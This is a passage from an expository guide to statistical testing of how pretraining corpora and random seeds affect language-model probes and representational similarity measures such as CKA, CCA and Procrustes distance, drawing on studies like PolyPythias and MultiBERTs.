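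The simplest remedy is to reduce each run to one number and do all the statistics on those numbers, as Krishnamachari (2026) recommends to students in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*. For attention heads, that number could be the share of heads in a run that attend to the previous token. Krishnamachari suggests ten seeds as a practical minimum. The individual measurements within a run still help with questions about that particular model.

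### The Multi-Bootstrap

Averaging each run over the test items leaves out the question of whether other items would have given a different result. Sellam and colleagues designed the Multi-Bootstrap to account for seeds and items together. A bootstrap imitates repeating an experiment by drawing new samples, with replacement, from the data already in hand. For two corpora it works as follows:

1. Make a table for each corpus with one row per test item and one column per run, and enter each run's score on each item.
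2. Draw as many items as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Use the same draw for both corpora.
3. Draw as many runs as there are, also with replacement. In a paired design, draw the seeds once and use the same seeds for both corpora. In an unpaired design, draw separately for each corpus.
4. Average the scores over the chosen items and runs for each corpus, and subtract one average from the other.
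5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for example 1,000 times.

The middle 95 percent of the resulting differences forms a confidence interval. The share of differences below zero is a one-sided p-value for testing whether A scores higher than B. If each run has several probe fits, the researcher averages over them in step 4.

Resampling only seeds or only items can make a result look too certain. In one of Sellam and colleagues' comparisons of gender bias, the p-value was 0.005 when they resampled only seeds, 0.053 with only items and 0.132 with both.

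Sellam and colleagues also prove that the method works if the seeds and items are independent random draws, the score is an average over items with finite variance, and the numbers of seeds and items both grow without limit in a fixed ratio. The distribution of the bootstrap differences around the observed difference then approaches that of the observed difference around the true one, and both are normal. They expect the method to work for some scores that aren't simple averages, such as calibration error, but haven't proved it. They also could not prove how quickly the approximation improves.

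A study with 10,000 test items and three runs is far from the theorem's limit in its number of runs. Resampling n values understates the variance of their average by a factor of (n − 1)/n, so the bootstrap misses a fifth of the seed variance with five runs and half of it with two. If item error is negligible and there are two runs per corpus, the 95 percent interval stretches from the smallest to the largest difference between an A run and a B run. It excludes zero whenever both runs on one corpus score higher than both runs on the other. With equivalent corpora, this gives a false positive a third of the time instead of the intended 5 percent.

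Knopov and Shvai tested the procedure in simulations with some item error. When seed variation dominated, its 95 percent intervals contained the true difference 84 percent of the time with two runs per method and close to 95 percent of the time with five to eight. For three runs or fewer, they recommend Welch's t interval instead. Intervals from a bootstrap over items alone contained the true difference about 53 percent of the time, however many runs there were.

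### Permutation tests

A permutation test does not require a normal distribution or a large number of runs. If the corpus makes no difference, every way of labelling n of the 2n runs A and the other n B was equally likely. The researcher computes the difference between the averages of the two groups for each labelling. The p-value is the share of labellings that give a difference at least as large, in either direction, as the observed one.

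The number of labelings is (2n)! / (n!)², which is small for small n. The real labeling and the same labeling with A and B swapped always count towards the p-value, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2 divided by the number of labelings. In a paired design, the researcher instead flips the sign of each pair's difference, which gives 2ⁿ combinations of signs.

| Runs per corpus | Labelings, unpaired | Smallest p | Sign flips, paired | Smallest p |
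|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 | 16 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 | 32 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 | 64 | 0.031 |

With three runs per corpus, a two-sided test that doesn't assume a particular distribution can't reach the 5 percent level, however large the gap. Such a test needs at least four runs per corpus in an unpaired study, or six pairs in a paired one. *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026) has three paired seeds in most of its comparisons and notes that the p-value of its sign test can't go below 0.25 even when every seed agrees. A t-test on three runs per corpus can give p = 0.01, but only because it assumes a normal distribution, which three runs are far too few to check.

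The labels are interchangeable only if the two corpora produce the same distribution of scores, not just the same average. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) makes the corresponding point about sign flips, which require the paired differences to be symmetric about zero. A small p-value could therefore come from a difference in spread. That would still be an effect of the data, but a claim that one corpus gives higher scores would need more evidence.

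### Distances between models

Representational similarity measures give a number for each pair of models rather than for each model. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) calls a difference between two representations detectable if it exceeds the average distance between networks that differ only in their seed. This threshold is sensible for comparing similarity measures, which is the paper's purpose, but it is too lenient for a significance test because roughly half of all pairs that differ only in their seed will also exceed it.

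To test for an effect of the corpus, a researcher can measure the distance between every pair of runs and compute

T = (average A–B distance) − ½ (average A–A distance + average B–B distance).

If the corpus has no effect, T should be near zero. To see why, treat the models as points in space and measure squared distances between them. Let V(A) be the average squared distance of the A runs from their centre, and V(B) the same for B. The average squared distance is then 2V(A) between two A runs and 2V(B) between two B runs. Between an A run and a B run, it is V(A) + V(B) plus the squared distance between the two centres. Subtracting the average of the two within-corpus values from the between-corpus value leaves only the squared distance between the centres. This argument is exact when the distance is one minus linear CKA (centred kernel alignment), a popular similarity measure. Linear CKA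 is the cosine of the angle between two models' matrices of inner products, so one minus it is half the squared distance between those matrices after each is scaled to length one. For other measures, the argument is only a guide.

Five runs per corpus give 25 distances between corpora and 20 within them, but a t-test on these 45 distances would be pseudoreplication. Each run appears in nine pairs, so one odd run can change a fifth of the data. The researcher should instead permute the run labels, sorting the distances again into "between" and "within" and recomputing T for each of the 252 labelings. The p-value is the share of labelings with a T at least as large as the observed one. Swapping A and B everywhere leaves T unchanged, so the smallest possible p-value is again 2/252, or 0.008. Having 45 distances doesn't lower this minimum, because the study still has only ten runs.

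T measures a shift in the centre. If corpus B produces more varied models around the same centre, T will stay near zero. To detect the difference in spread, the researcher would have to compare the A–A distances with the B–B distances, again by permuting runs.

### Many layers and many features

Researchers who study representations usually test more than one quantity. A researcher who tests each of 12 layers at the 5 percent level would have a 46 percent chance of at least one false positive if the layers were independent. Layers of the same model resemble one another, so the true chance is lower but still well above 5 percent. With 10,000 dictionary features and no real effect, about 500 would appear significant. Picking the layer with the largest gap and then testing only that layer causes the same problem.

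Holm's method, a standard correction for multiple tests, sorts the m p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *Probe with Participation Trophies* applies it within seven groups of 10 to 150 related tests. But Holm's method works badly with permutation tests on a few runs. For 12 layers, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0042, and a test with five runs per corpus can't produce one below 0.008, so no layer could pass. Six runs per corpus would be enough for 12 layers, but 10,000 features would take 11.

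A better approach with few runs is to include the search over layers in the permutation test. For each labeling, the researcher computes the difference at every layer, divides it by that layer's standard error and keeps the largest result. The p-value is the share of labelings whose largest result is at least as large as the one from the true labeling. This accounts for the similarity between layers, and the smallest possible p-value stays at 0.008 however many layers there are. Researchers can also choose one layer or one summary number before training and report everything else as exploration.

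### Showing that the corpus makes little difference

Two corpora may still differ in their effects even if the measured gap is not statistically significant. Suppose five runs per corpus give a gap of 0.5 points, with a seed standard deviation of 1 point. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −1.0 to 2.0 points, so the data are compatible with no effect and also with an effect twice the seed standard deviation.

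Comparing the gap with the wrong spread can also hide a real effect. *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026) tested small image classifiers with three seeds on each of ten splits of the data. In one setting, the effect was smaller than the difference between most pairs of runs that shared a method and a split. Its confidence interval still excluded zero, because averages over many runs vary much less than single runs. A gap between averages has to be judged against the noise floor for an average of n runs, which is σ/√n.

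To claim that the corpus makes little difference, a researcher has to choose a margin δ before the experiment, meaning the smallest gap that would matter in practice. Knopov and Shvai use a standard method, which declares two procedures equivalent if the 90 percent confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −δ and δ. With five runs per corpus and s = 1, the interval extends 1.18 points either side of the observed gap. A study of that size could not establish equivalence within 1 point even if the two averages were identical. If the true gap is zero, an 80 percent chance of success requires

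n ≥ 2σ²(1.645 + 1.282)² / δ²,

which comes to 18 runs per corpus when σ and δ are both 1 point. Halving the margin quadruples the number.

A real effect can be too small to matter. Knopov and Shvai compared two fine-tuning learning rates across the 25 MultiBERTs and found a difference of 0.84 points on SST-2, with a 90 percent interval from 0.67 to 1.01. The learning rate clearly has an effect, and the effect is clearly smaller than 2 points, but 25 pairs were not quite enough to show that it is smaller than 1. They also compared one million pretraining steps with two million on RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another. With five pairs, the interval was 11 points wide, too wide to support a conclusion.

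Planning such a study requires an estimate of σ, and a small pilot tends to give one that is too low. Knopov and Shvai simulated the process on 1,000 small image classifiers, using five pilot runs per method to choose the size of the main experiment. The plan was meant to succeed 80 percent of the time but succeeded only 60 to 66 percent. Using an upper confidence bound for the variance instead of the estimate raised the success rate to between 78 and 80 percent, but required about one and a half times as many runs.

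## How much probe results vary between seeds

Few studies have published the standard deviation of probe scores across pretraining runs. Many papers report a spread over "random seeds", but those seeds usually control the probe and its data, while the language model stays the same.

### Five sources of variation

| Source | What the researcher repeats | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed | The whole pretraining run | Corpus, recipe and probing data |
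| Probe training sample | The draw of labelled examples | The language model |
| Probe initialisation | The probe's starting weights | The language model and the labelled examples |
| Test sample | The draw of test items | The language model and the fitted probe |
| Choice of layer | The selection of a layer, on fresh data | The language model and the candidate layers |

A nested design separates the first three. The researcher trains n runs, draws k samples of labelled examples for each run, and fits m probes to each sample from different starting weights. If R, S and P are the variances due to runs, samples and probe initialisation, the average of all the scores has variance

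R/n + S/(nk) + P/(nkm).

The variance among probes fitted to the same sample estimates P. The variance among sample averages within one run estimates S + P/m, so subtracting P/m leaves S. The variance among run averages estimates R + S/k + P/(km), so subtracting the last two terms leaves R.

Suppose the standard deviations are 1 point for runs, 1 point for samples and 0.5 points for probe initialisation. With one probe per run, scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of √(1 + 1 + 0.25) = 1.5 points. With four samples and three probes per sample, this falls to 1.13 points, close to the 1 point due to the runs. Fitting a probe takes far less compute than pretraining a model, so the extra probes are usually worthwhile.

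A researcher who fits only one probe per run can still test a corpus difference correctly, because the spread between runs already includes the noise from the probes.

Most studies use the same labelled examples for every run. A lucky sample then raises all the scores, and this shared increase cancels when the researcher compares corpora, as does the effect of a shared set of test items. To measure the effects of sampling that don't cancel, the researcher can draw several samples and use each of them on every run.

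Picking the layer with the best score can also bias that score upward. If 12 layers were equally informative and their scores had independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best score would be about 1.6 points too high on average. Real layers have correlated errors, so the bias is smaller. It cancels in a comparison of two corpora only if the scores are about equally noisy on both. Choosing the layer on separate data removes the bias, and repeating the choice for every run includes its variability in the noise floor.

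### What the published spreads measure

*Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports the accuracy of syntax probes on seven released models, with three probe-training seeds each. The standard deviation across seeds ranges from 0 to 6.4 points. The largest is for the base version of Gemma-4 E4B, where the three accuracies are 60.4, 47.9 and 62.5 percent. All the accuracies are multiples of 1/48, which suggests a test set of only 48 items, so a single item would move the score by about 2 points. The paper also calculates the variance by dividing by the number of seeds, three. The usual formula for a sample divides by two, which would raise the largest standard deviation from 6.4 to 7.9 points.

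*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trains probes to distinguish correct from incorrect answers, and its seeds change the split between training and test data. It scores the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5. The standard deviation of the AUC across seeds was below 0.02 for ten of eleven models. When probes were trained on one dataset and tested on another, the standard deviation reached about 0.20 for Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B. The paper runs t-tests across these seeds, but their results apply only to these particular models.

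In the three-seed replication in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), each seed sets both the data split and the probe's starting weights, so the spread combines S and P. This suits the paper's purpose of judging the overall variability of probe accuracy. The probe in *The Confidence Manifold* is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. It has a single best solution, so P is zero if the fitting procedure converges.

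An older study, *Probing What Different NLP Tasks Teach Machines about Function Word Comprehension* (2019), varied the language model itself. It ran its probes on sentence encoders with five random initialisations and found an average standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. It used this figure to judge differences between encoders pretrained on different tasks. Language modelling seemed the most useful task overall, but its lead over two others was within the range of random variation.

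### Minimum description length

Even when the language model is fixed, a probe's accuracy can vary too much between probe seeds to rank two layers. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, trained probes to recognise parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Layer 1 scored higher with one probe seed (97.48 percent, against 97.31 for layer 2), but layer 2 scored higher with another (97.48 percent, against 97.38 for layer 1).

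A large probe can also reach high accuracy by memorising. Voita and Titov gave every word a random part-of-speech tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. On ELMo's bottom layer, which ignores context, the probe predicted the random tags with 96.3 percent accuracy and the real ones with 93.7 percent.

Their alternative measures how much information someone would need to send the labels to a person who has only the activations. If sender and receiver share a probe that gives the correct label probability p, sending that label costs −log₂ p bits. A label with probability 0.5 costs 1 bit, and one with probability 0.99 costs about 0.015 bits. But the receiver doesn't have the probe, so the sender has to transmit that too. The total is the codelength,

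L = KL(p(θ)‖q(θ)) − E[Σ log₂ P(y | x, θ)],

where θ stands for the probe's weights, q(θ) is a distribution over weights that both people agree on beforehand, and p(θ) is the distribution after training. The expectation E is over weights drawn from p(θ). The divergence KL(p‖q) is the cost of sending the probe. It is small if the weights stay close to what q predicts, and Voita and Titov use a q that favours weights of zero. Training the probe to minimise L therefore rewards both correct labels and a simple probe, and the final value of L is the measurement.

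The probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags had a longer codelength (267 kilobits, compared with 163). For the real tags, the codelength was 85 kilobits at layer 1 and 103 at layer 2, and the layers' codelengths remained well separated across five probe seeds.

Voita and Titov also tested an online code, which needs no special probe. The sender transmits the labels in blocks, and after each block the sender and receiver both refit an ordinary probe to everything sent so far. The codelength is short if the probe learns from few examples. It was 96 kilobits for layer 1 and 115 for layer 2.

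These results show that codelength is less sensitive than accuracy to the probe's own seed. The comparison used a single pretrained ELMo, so it doesn't show whether codelength also varies less between pretraining runs.

### The PolyPythias probing study

In the PolyPythias study, van der Wal and colleagues applied this kind of probe to all 50 runs throughout training. They used seven tasks:

- part-of-speech tagging, with 51 categories
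- dependency parsing, which here means labelling each word's grammatical relation to the word it depends on
- named entity recognition, with 18 types such as people and organisations
- coreference, which concerns expressions that refer to the same thing
- semantic tagging, with 69 categories of meaning
- sentiment
- topic, with 20 categories.

Training fits the probe and its layer weights together by minimising the codelength, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a layer.

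Van der Wal and colleagues report macro-F1, codelength ratios and subspace angles. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the classes in a task, with each class weighted equally. A class's F1 score is high only if the probe finds most of its members and rarely applies the label to anything else. The codelength ratio divides the codelength for the trained model by the codelength for the same model before training, so values near zero mean that training made the labels much easier to learn. Subspace angles show how much a probe changes between two consecutive checkpoints. A probe's weights for its classes span a subspace of the activation space. If the columns of A and B are perpendicular unit vectors that span two such subspaces, the singular values of AᵀB are the cosines of the angles between them. An angle of 0° means that the subspaces share a direction, and 90° means no overlap.

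Macro-F1 began to improve around step 1,000, rose quickly until step 10,000 and then stayed stable for most tasks, except in the smallest models. Larger models scored higher. The codelength ratio followed a similar course. It ended at similar values across model sizes for grammatical tasks, but for tasks about meaning, such as entities and sentiment, it ended 5 to 10 percentage points lower in models above 100 million parameters than in smaller ones. The subspace angles rose until step 1,000, stayed level until step 10,000 and then fell to about 20°.

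A corpus comparison needs the standard deviations between seeds, but these appear only as shaded bands in a figure, not in a table by task and model size. Anyone can recover them by fitting new probes to the released models. Fitting one probe for each task on each final model would require 350 probes. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) needed 10 to 60 minutes on one GPU to train each probe of this kind on BERT models. At that speed, all 350 would take roughly 60 to 350 GPU hours. Training several probes per pretraining run would then separate the variance due to pretraining from the variance due to probe training.

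If the two failed 410M runs also do badly on the probes, most of the standard deviation at that size could come from them.

Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that token representations remain similar across seeds. The scores support this if "similar" means that each run encodes about as much information about a task and makes it about as easy to extract. The subspace angles compare checkpoints of the same run, so they don't show whether different runs settle into the same directions or different ones.

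The study also reports average correlations between model sizes of 0.99 for macro-F1, 0.98 for the codelength ratio and 0.94 for the subspace angles, computed over all tasks and checkpoints together. Models of every size start untrained, improve over the same period and do better on some tasks than others. That shared pattern could produce very high correlations even if final scores varied by several points between seeds, so these correlations can't be used as a noise floor.

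### Equal accuracy with different directions, layers or errors

Suppose two runs each represent whether a statement is true with two numbers. In run 1, true statements have the activation (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0). In run 2, true statements have (0, 1) and false ones (0, −1). A probe fitted to run 1 uses the first number and is always right. In run 2 the first number is always zero, so the same probe can't distinguish true statements from false ones. A new probe fitted to run 2 uses the second number and is also always right. Rotating run 2's activations a quarter turn clockwise would make the first probe work perfectly on them.

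Two runs can also have the same best probe accuracy but reach it at different layers. For example, a probe might get 90 percent at layer 4 and 80 percent at layer 8 on run 1, and the reverse on run 2. Comparing the runs only at layer 4 would show a 10-point gap in favour of run 1, and the gap would be reversed at layer 8.

Probes from two runs may also make different errors. If each probe gets 90 of 100 statements right, their errors could fall on the same ten statements or on 20 different ones. If their errors were independent, the probes would disagree on 18 statements on average.

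An average score can also hide changes in individual classes. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that the probe's scores for people and organisations kept improving late in training, after most other entity types had levelled off. Training on a corpus with more names might mainly affect these classes. With 18 equally weighted types, a 9-point gain on one type raises macro-F1 by only half a point, which could easily be less than the variation between seeds. A researcher who expects such an effect should choose the relevant classes before training and measure how much their scores vary between seeds.

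Van der Wal and colleagues adopted their method from Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, who had applied it to five MultiBERTs runs, using the same seven tasks plus question answering and inference between sentences. Performance differed little between seeds, though here too the standard deviations appear only in plots. The average depth at which the probes found each kind of information also varied little. But the probes' subspaces were more than 80° apart between seeds at every checkpoint.

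An angle that large is close to what chance would produce. Activations in these models have 768 dimensions, and two random directions in such a space are usually within 4° of perpendicular. Independent seeds put the coordinates in an arbitrary order, so the angle would be large even if both runs encoded the same information. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues do not describe aligning the models before comparing them.

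They also retrained the early part of each run from its original initial weights, on a slightly different version of the corpus. The subspaces of these models were only about 60° from those of the originals. They concluded that the initial weights affect the subspaces more than small changes in the data do. But models with the same initial weights also start with the same coordinates, so the smaller angle may reflect shared coordinates as much as any similarity in what the models learned.

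The choice of baseline for an angle can reverse a conclusion about corpora. Suppose models trained on corpora A and B share their initial weights, and their probes are 60° apart. That angle looks small next to the 80° between different seeds, but large next to the 20° between consecutive PolyPythias checkpoints. The appropriate baseline is the angle between probes from models that share their initial weights and corpus but differ in data order. A researcher could measure this angle using the three PolyPythias runs at 160M parameters that vary only the data order.

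### Using one run's probe on another

A classifier trained on one run might still work on another if the researcher first learns a map between their activations. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested this in *All Roads Lead to Rome?* with pairs of MultiBERTs fine-tuned on the same task. They mapped one model's last-layer activations into the other model's space and passed the result to the second model's classifier. For the mapping, they tried linear regression, canonical correlation analysis (CCA, a linear method that finds the most strongly correlated directions), an ordinary neural network and an invertible one. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent.

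| Task | Random labels | Linear regression | CCA | Ordinary network | Reversible network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference between sentences) | 33.6 | 37.2 | 30.4 | 29.6 | 75.8 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 50.4 | 54.1 | 45.5 | 64.3 | 74.0 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 52.9 | 45.9 | 51.7 | 53.6 | 86.3 |

The classifier did little better than chance with the linear maps. The ordinary network brought the activations closest to their targets on average, but the classifier still did badly on two of the three tasks. A small average distance evidently doesn't guarantee that a map preserves the directions a classifier depends on.

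Linear alignment may still have worked for some pairs of seeds, since the accuracies for linear regression had standard deviations of 24 to 31 points. Ren and colleagues also found that fine-tuning roughly doubled the largest differences between the models' deeper layers, and probing studies often use models without fine-tuning. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), researchers used a learned map to transfer probes from a 70M Pythia model to a 160M one. The transferred probes worked reasonably well on most datasets, but did poorly at identifying programming languages and human languages until the researchers refitted them. The two models differ in size, so this result is only indirect evidence about seeds.

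A probe needs no alignment to transfer between models that come from the same pretraining run. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones on the base version of Mistral-7B and applied them to the version tuned to follow instructions. On statements about cities, these probes scored 95.8 percent, and probes trained on the tuned model itself scored 95.9. On Spanish–English translations, the transferred probes scored 88.8 percent and the tuned model's own probes 84.1. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) also fits a belief probe once and applies it unchanged to fine-tuned versions of a model, with checks for drift. The same procedure could fail badly on models pretrained separately on two corpora, and a researcher might mistake the failure for an effect of the data.

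### Truth and belief probes

A brief search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 that repeat probes for truth, factual knowledge or belief across pretraining seeds. The closest match is the sentiment task in PolyPythias.

Some studies use a model with random weights as the control instead. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones and trained four kinds of probe to separate true from false statements about animals. The probes' AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, against 1.0 for the pretrained model. This is good evidence that the separation came from pretraining and not from the probes, but it doesn't show how much the result would change if Llama were pretrained again. This dataset would also be a poor choice for measuring seed variation, because every seed might reach 1.0 even if the runs differed on harder statements.

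A truth probe may vary between seeds even when the loss is stable. In *Physics of Language Models*, perplexity on Wikipedia, a measure of prediction error, was relatively stable across eight seeds, but accuracy on many benchmarks was not. Truth probe results might follow either pattern. Fitting truth probes to the ten final 410M PolyPythias models would give a first estimate of how much their results vary between seeds without any new pretraining, although models that small store relatively few facts.

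## How much whole layers differ between seeds

A probe measures one property the researcher chose in advance, so training on a different corpus could change much of a layer without changing the probe's score. A representational similarity measure compares two whole layers and gives a single number. To interpret that number for models trained on corpora A and B, a researcher needs the scores of model pairs that differ only in seed, and those scores vary greatly between measures.

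### What each measure ignores

Let A and B be the two layers' activation matrices, with one row per neuron, one column per input, and each neuron's average subtracted. Let ‖X‖ be the square root of the sum of X's squared entries.

Linear CKA is

CKA = ‖ABᵀ‖² / (‖AAᵀ‖ ‖BBᵀ‖).

It equals 1 if one layer is a rotated or reordered copy of the other, even if all the activations in one are larger by the same factor.

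The Procrustes distance rotates one layer to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left over:

d = min ‖B − RA‖², over all matrices R with RᵀR = I.

Researchers usually scale A and B to length 1 first, so that d lies between 0 and 2. d is then unaffected by the same changes as CKA.

CCA finds the direction in each layer along which the two layers' activations correlate most strongly. It then finds a second pair of directions uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The distance is one minus the average of these correlations. A common variant, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), gives more weight to directions that account for more of the activations. Applying an invertible linear transformation to a layer's activations changes neither distance, even if the transformation stretches some directions and shrinks others.

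The last method, from neuroscience, starts with a representational dissimilarity matrix, a table of the distances between a model's activations for every pair of inputs. The researcher makes one table per model and correlates their entries. With Euclidean distances, the result doesn't depend on rotation, neuron order or overall scale.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and a researcher tests it on four sentences. In run 1, the first neuron's value is 2 for sentences about cities and −2 for sentences about people. The second neuron's value is 1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones. Run 2 is identical except that the second neuron's values are 0.1 and −0.1.

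| Measure | Run 1 against run 2 | Two identical runs |
|---|---|---|
| CCA or PWCCA distance | 0 | 0 |
| Linear CKA | 0.97 | 1 |
| Squared correlation of Euclidean distances | 0.97 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance, after scaling | 0.17 | 0 |

The signal for truth is ten times weaker in run 2, but the CCA distance is zero and CKA hardly changes. Whether the weakening matters depends on the researcher's question. A linear probe could still separate true from false sentences perfectly in both runs, so in that sense a CCA distance of zero is correct. If the activations also contained noise, the probe would do much worse on run 2.

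CCA also needs many more inputs than neurons. With fewer inputs than neurons, it can generally find perfect correlations between unrelated layers. A study of BERT-Base, which has 768 neurons in each layer's output, would need several thousand sentences to be safe.

### Ten image classifiers that differ only in their initial weights

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten image classifiers in each of two architectures on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. Every network saw the same images in the same order, and networks of the same architecture differed only in their initial weights. Accuracy ranged from 84.4 to 85.9 percent in the All-CNN-C architecture and from 77.6 to 78.95 percent in All-CNN-7.

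They then showed each network 1,000 test images, 100 from each category, and computed a distance matrix for every layer. The distance between two images is one minus the correlation between their activation vectors. Each matrix contains 499,500 distances, and the squared correlation between two networks' matrices gives their shared variance.

The networks were nearly the same in the first layer, but their shared variance fell with depth, to 44 percent in All-CNN-C and 71 percent in All-CNN-7 (correlations of about 0.67 and 0.84). In the later layers of All-CNN-C, a layer resembled other layers of its own network more than it resembled the same layer in a different network. Ten runs of AlexNet, a larger classifier trained on a much larger set of photographs, showed a similar decline. Their shared variance fell to a low of 62 percent in a fully connected layer near the end, then rose to 84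 percent in the penultimate layer.

To judge how large these differences are, Mehrer and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into two halves with the same ten categories but no images in common. They trained five pairs of networks, with the two networks in each pair starting from the same weights but training on different halves. The variance shared within pairs fell with depth about as much as it had between networks that differed only in seed. Changing only the initial weights therefore altered the layers about as much as replacing every training image.

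Both halves are samples from one collection, and two different sources could have produced a larger gap. The comparison also rests on only five pairs of networks, each trained on half the usual number of images. Mehrer and colleagues trained further networks on different categories, five in each half, but in the text they describe only the comparison with separate images.

The noise floor also depends on the choice of distance. In the final layer of All-CNN-C, the shared variance was 44 percent with correlation distance and 74 percent with Euclidean distance, so changing the distance more than halves the unshared variance for the same networks. Euclidean distance partly reflects how strongly each image activates the layer overall, which may hide finer differences in the pattern of activation.

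The training recipe also affects how much layers differ between seeds. When Mehrer and colleagues trained All-CNN-C with dropout, switching off 60 percent of units at random, the shared variance in the final layer rose from 44 to 65 percent.

### Why categories agree better than individual images

The same final layer looks far more stable when we compare categories instead of individual images. Mehrer and colleagues averaged the activations of the 100 images in each category and computed the distances between the ten averages. The networks' distance matrices shared 88 percent of their variance, compared with 44 percent when the distances were between individual images.

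A classifier's training objective requires it to separate dogs from trucks but doesn't specify where a particular dog should lie among the other dogs, so each run can arrange the images within a category differently. Averaging over 100 images cancels most of these differences and leaves the positions of the categories. The objective doesn't fix those positions either, but they may agree across runs because dogs look more like cats than like trucks, whatever the initial weights.

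Averaging alone can't account for the agreement. When Mehrer and colleagues sorted the images into ten random groups and averaged each group, 95 percent of the results lay between 0.14 and 0.81, below the 0.88 for real categories. For distances between images of the same category alone, the shared variance fell with depth about as much as it did for all images.

Two further results fit this explanation. Layers that separated the categories more strongly were less consistent between networks, with a correlation of −0.92 across layers. The final layers were also most alike after the first pass through the training data and became less alike as accuracy improved. Early in training, the distances probably still reflect the images' raw appearance, which is the same for every run.

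If language models behave in the same way, a study that averages activations over many legal texts and many recipes would have a much lower noise floor than one that compares individual sentences. Averaging would also hide any effect of the corpus on how a model arranges texts within a genre. Researchers therefore need to measure the noise floor at the level their claim is about, whether that is genres or individual sentences.

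### Seeds against layers in BERT

Of the measures applied to language models, those based on CCA show the largest differences between seeds. Ding and colleagues took ten BERT-Base models pretrained from different seeds, formed five pairs, and measured the distance from each layer of one model to every layer of both models. By PWCCA, layer 7 of the first model was further from layer 7 of the second than from any other layer of its own model. Taken at face value, this result means that changing the seed alters a layer more than several layers of processing do.

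With CKA, layer 7 of one model was closer to layer 7 of the model trained from another seed than to layers 4 and 10 of its own model, so seeds differed less than layers three steps apart. With the Procrustes distance, layers had to be four or five steps apart to differ more than seeds did.

These results seem to favour CKA, because the ten models behave similarly. The accuracy of linear probes on the BERT models supports this view, since it depended strongly on the layer and only weakly on the seed. But a measure can also give a small distance between seeds because it responds weakly to all differences.

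Ding and colleagues tested this by damaging a layer. They split the activations of BERT's last layer into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the variation between inputs they account for. They deleted the components one at a time, smallest first, and noted when the damaged layer became further from the original than two seeds typically are from each other. They also tracked the accuracy of a linear probe for sentiment, which was 80 percent on the intact layer, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

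| Measure | Components deleted before the distance exceeds the seed baseline | Probe accuracy at that point | Rank correlation with HANS accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% | 0.57 |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% | 0.55 |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% | 0.46 |

Under CKA, deleting all but about 23 of the 768 components still looks like an ordinary difference between seeds, even though the probe loses more than half of its advantage over guessing. CKA could therefore miss the effect of a corpus that weakened the same information to the same degree.

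The last column of the table comes from a test of whether differences between seeds are only noise. Ding and colleagues used 100 copies of one pretrained BERT, each fine-tuned with a different seed to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models' accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent on a part of HANS where relying on shared words gives the wrong answer. Using only ordinary sentences as inputs, the researchers measured how far each model's layers were from those of the most accurate model. These distances correlated with the gap in HANS accuracy, more strongly when measured with PWCCA or Procrustes than with CKA. Some of the variation that makes PWCCA look unreliable therefore reflects real differences in how the models behave.

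But when both the pretraining and the fine-tuning seed varied, no measure had an average correlation above 0.25 with accuracy on two other difficult tests.

### A low noise floor is not enough

When comparing corpora, the size of the data effect relative to the variation between seeds matters more than the noise floor itself. An insensitive measure can shrink both. For example, a measure that always returned the same number would have a noise floor of zero but couldn't detect any data effect.

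The three measures differ in how much weight they give to large components. In the example with two neurons, the first neuron's values in run 1 are twice as large as the second's. CCA weights the two neurons equally, the Procrustes distance weights the first four times as much as the second, and CKA weights it 16 times as much. CKA therefore mostly compares the few largest components, while CCA weights the smallest as much as the largest. PWCCA only partly corrects CCA's equal weighting.

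In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) measured which components different seeds have in common. They trained 20 image classifiers that differed only in their initial weights and extracted 36,596 principal components from layers throughout the networks. They then used regression to predict each component's value on new images from the activations of each other network separately. A component's score is the median correlation between predicted and actual values.

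Most components scored near zero, so they were specific to one network. A small group scored close to 1, and every layer examined contained some of these shared components. Shared components tended to be large, though some of the ten largest in a layer scored low.

If BERT's layers have a similar structure, that would explain Ding and colleagues' results. CKA would depend mainly on components that most runs share, while CCA would depend largely on the many components unique to each run. But Chen and Bonner studied only vision networks and tested the predictions on only 872 images. Some small components may have scored near zero because the regression had too little data to predict them, although the pattern persisted when Chen and Bonner matched components one to one instead of using regression.

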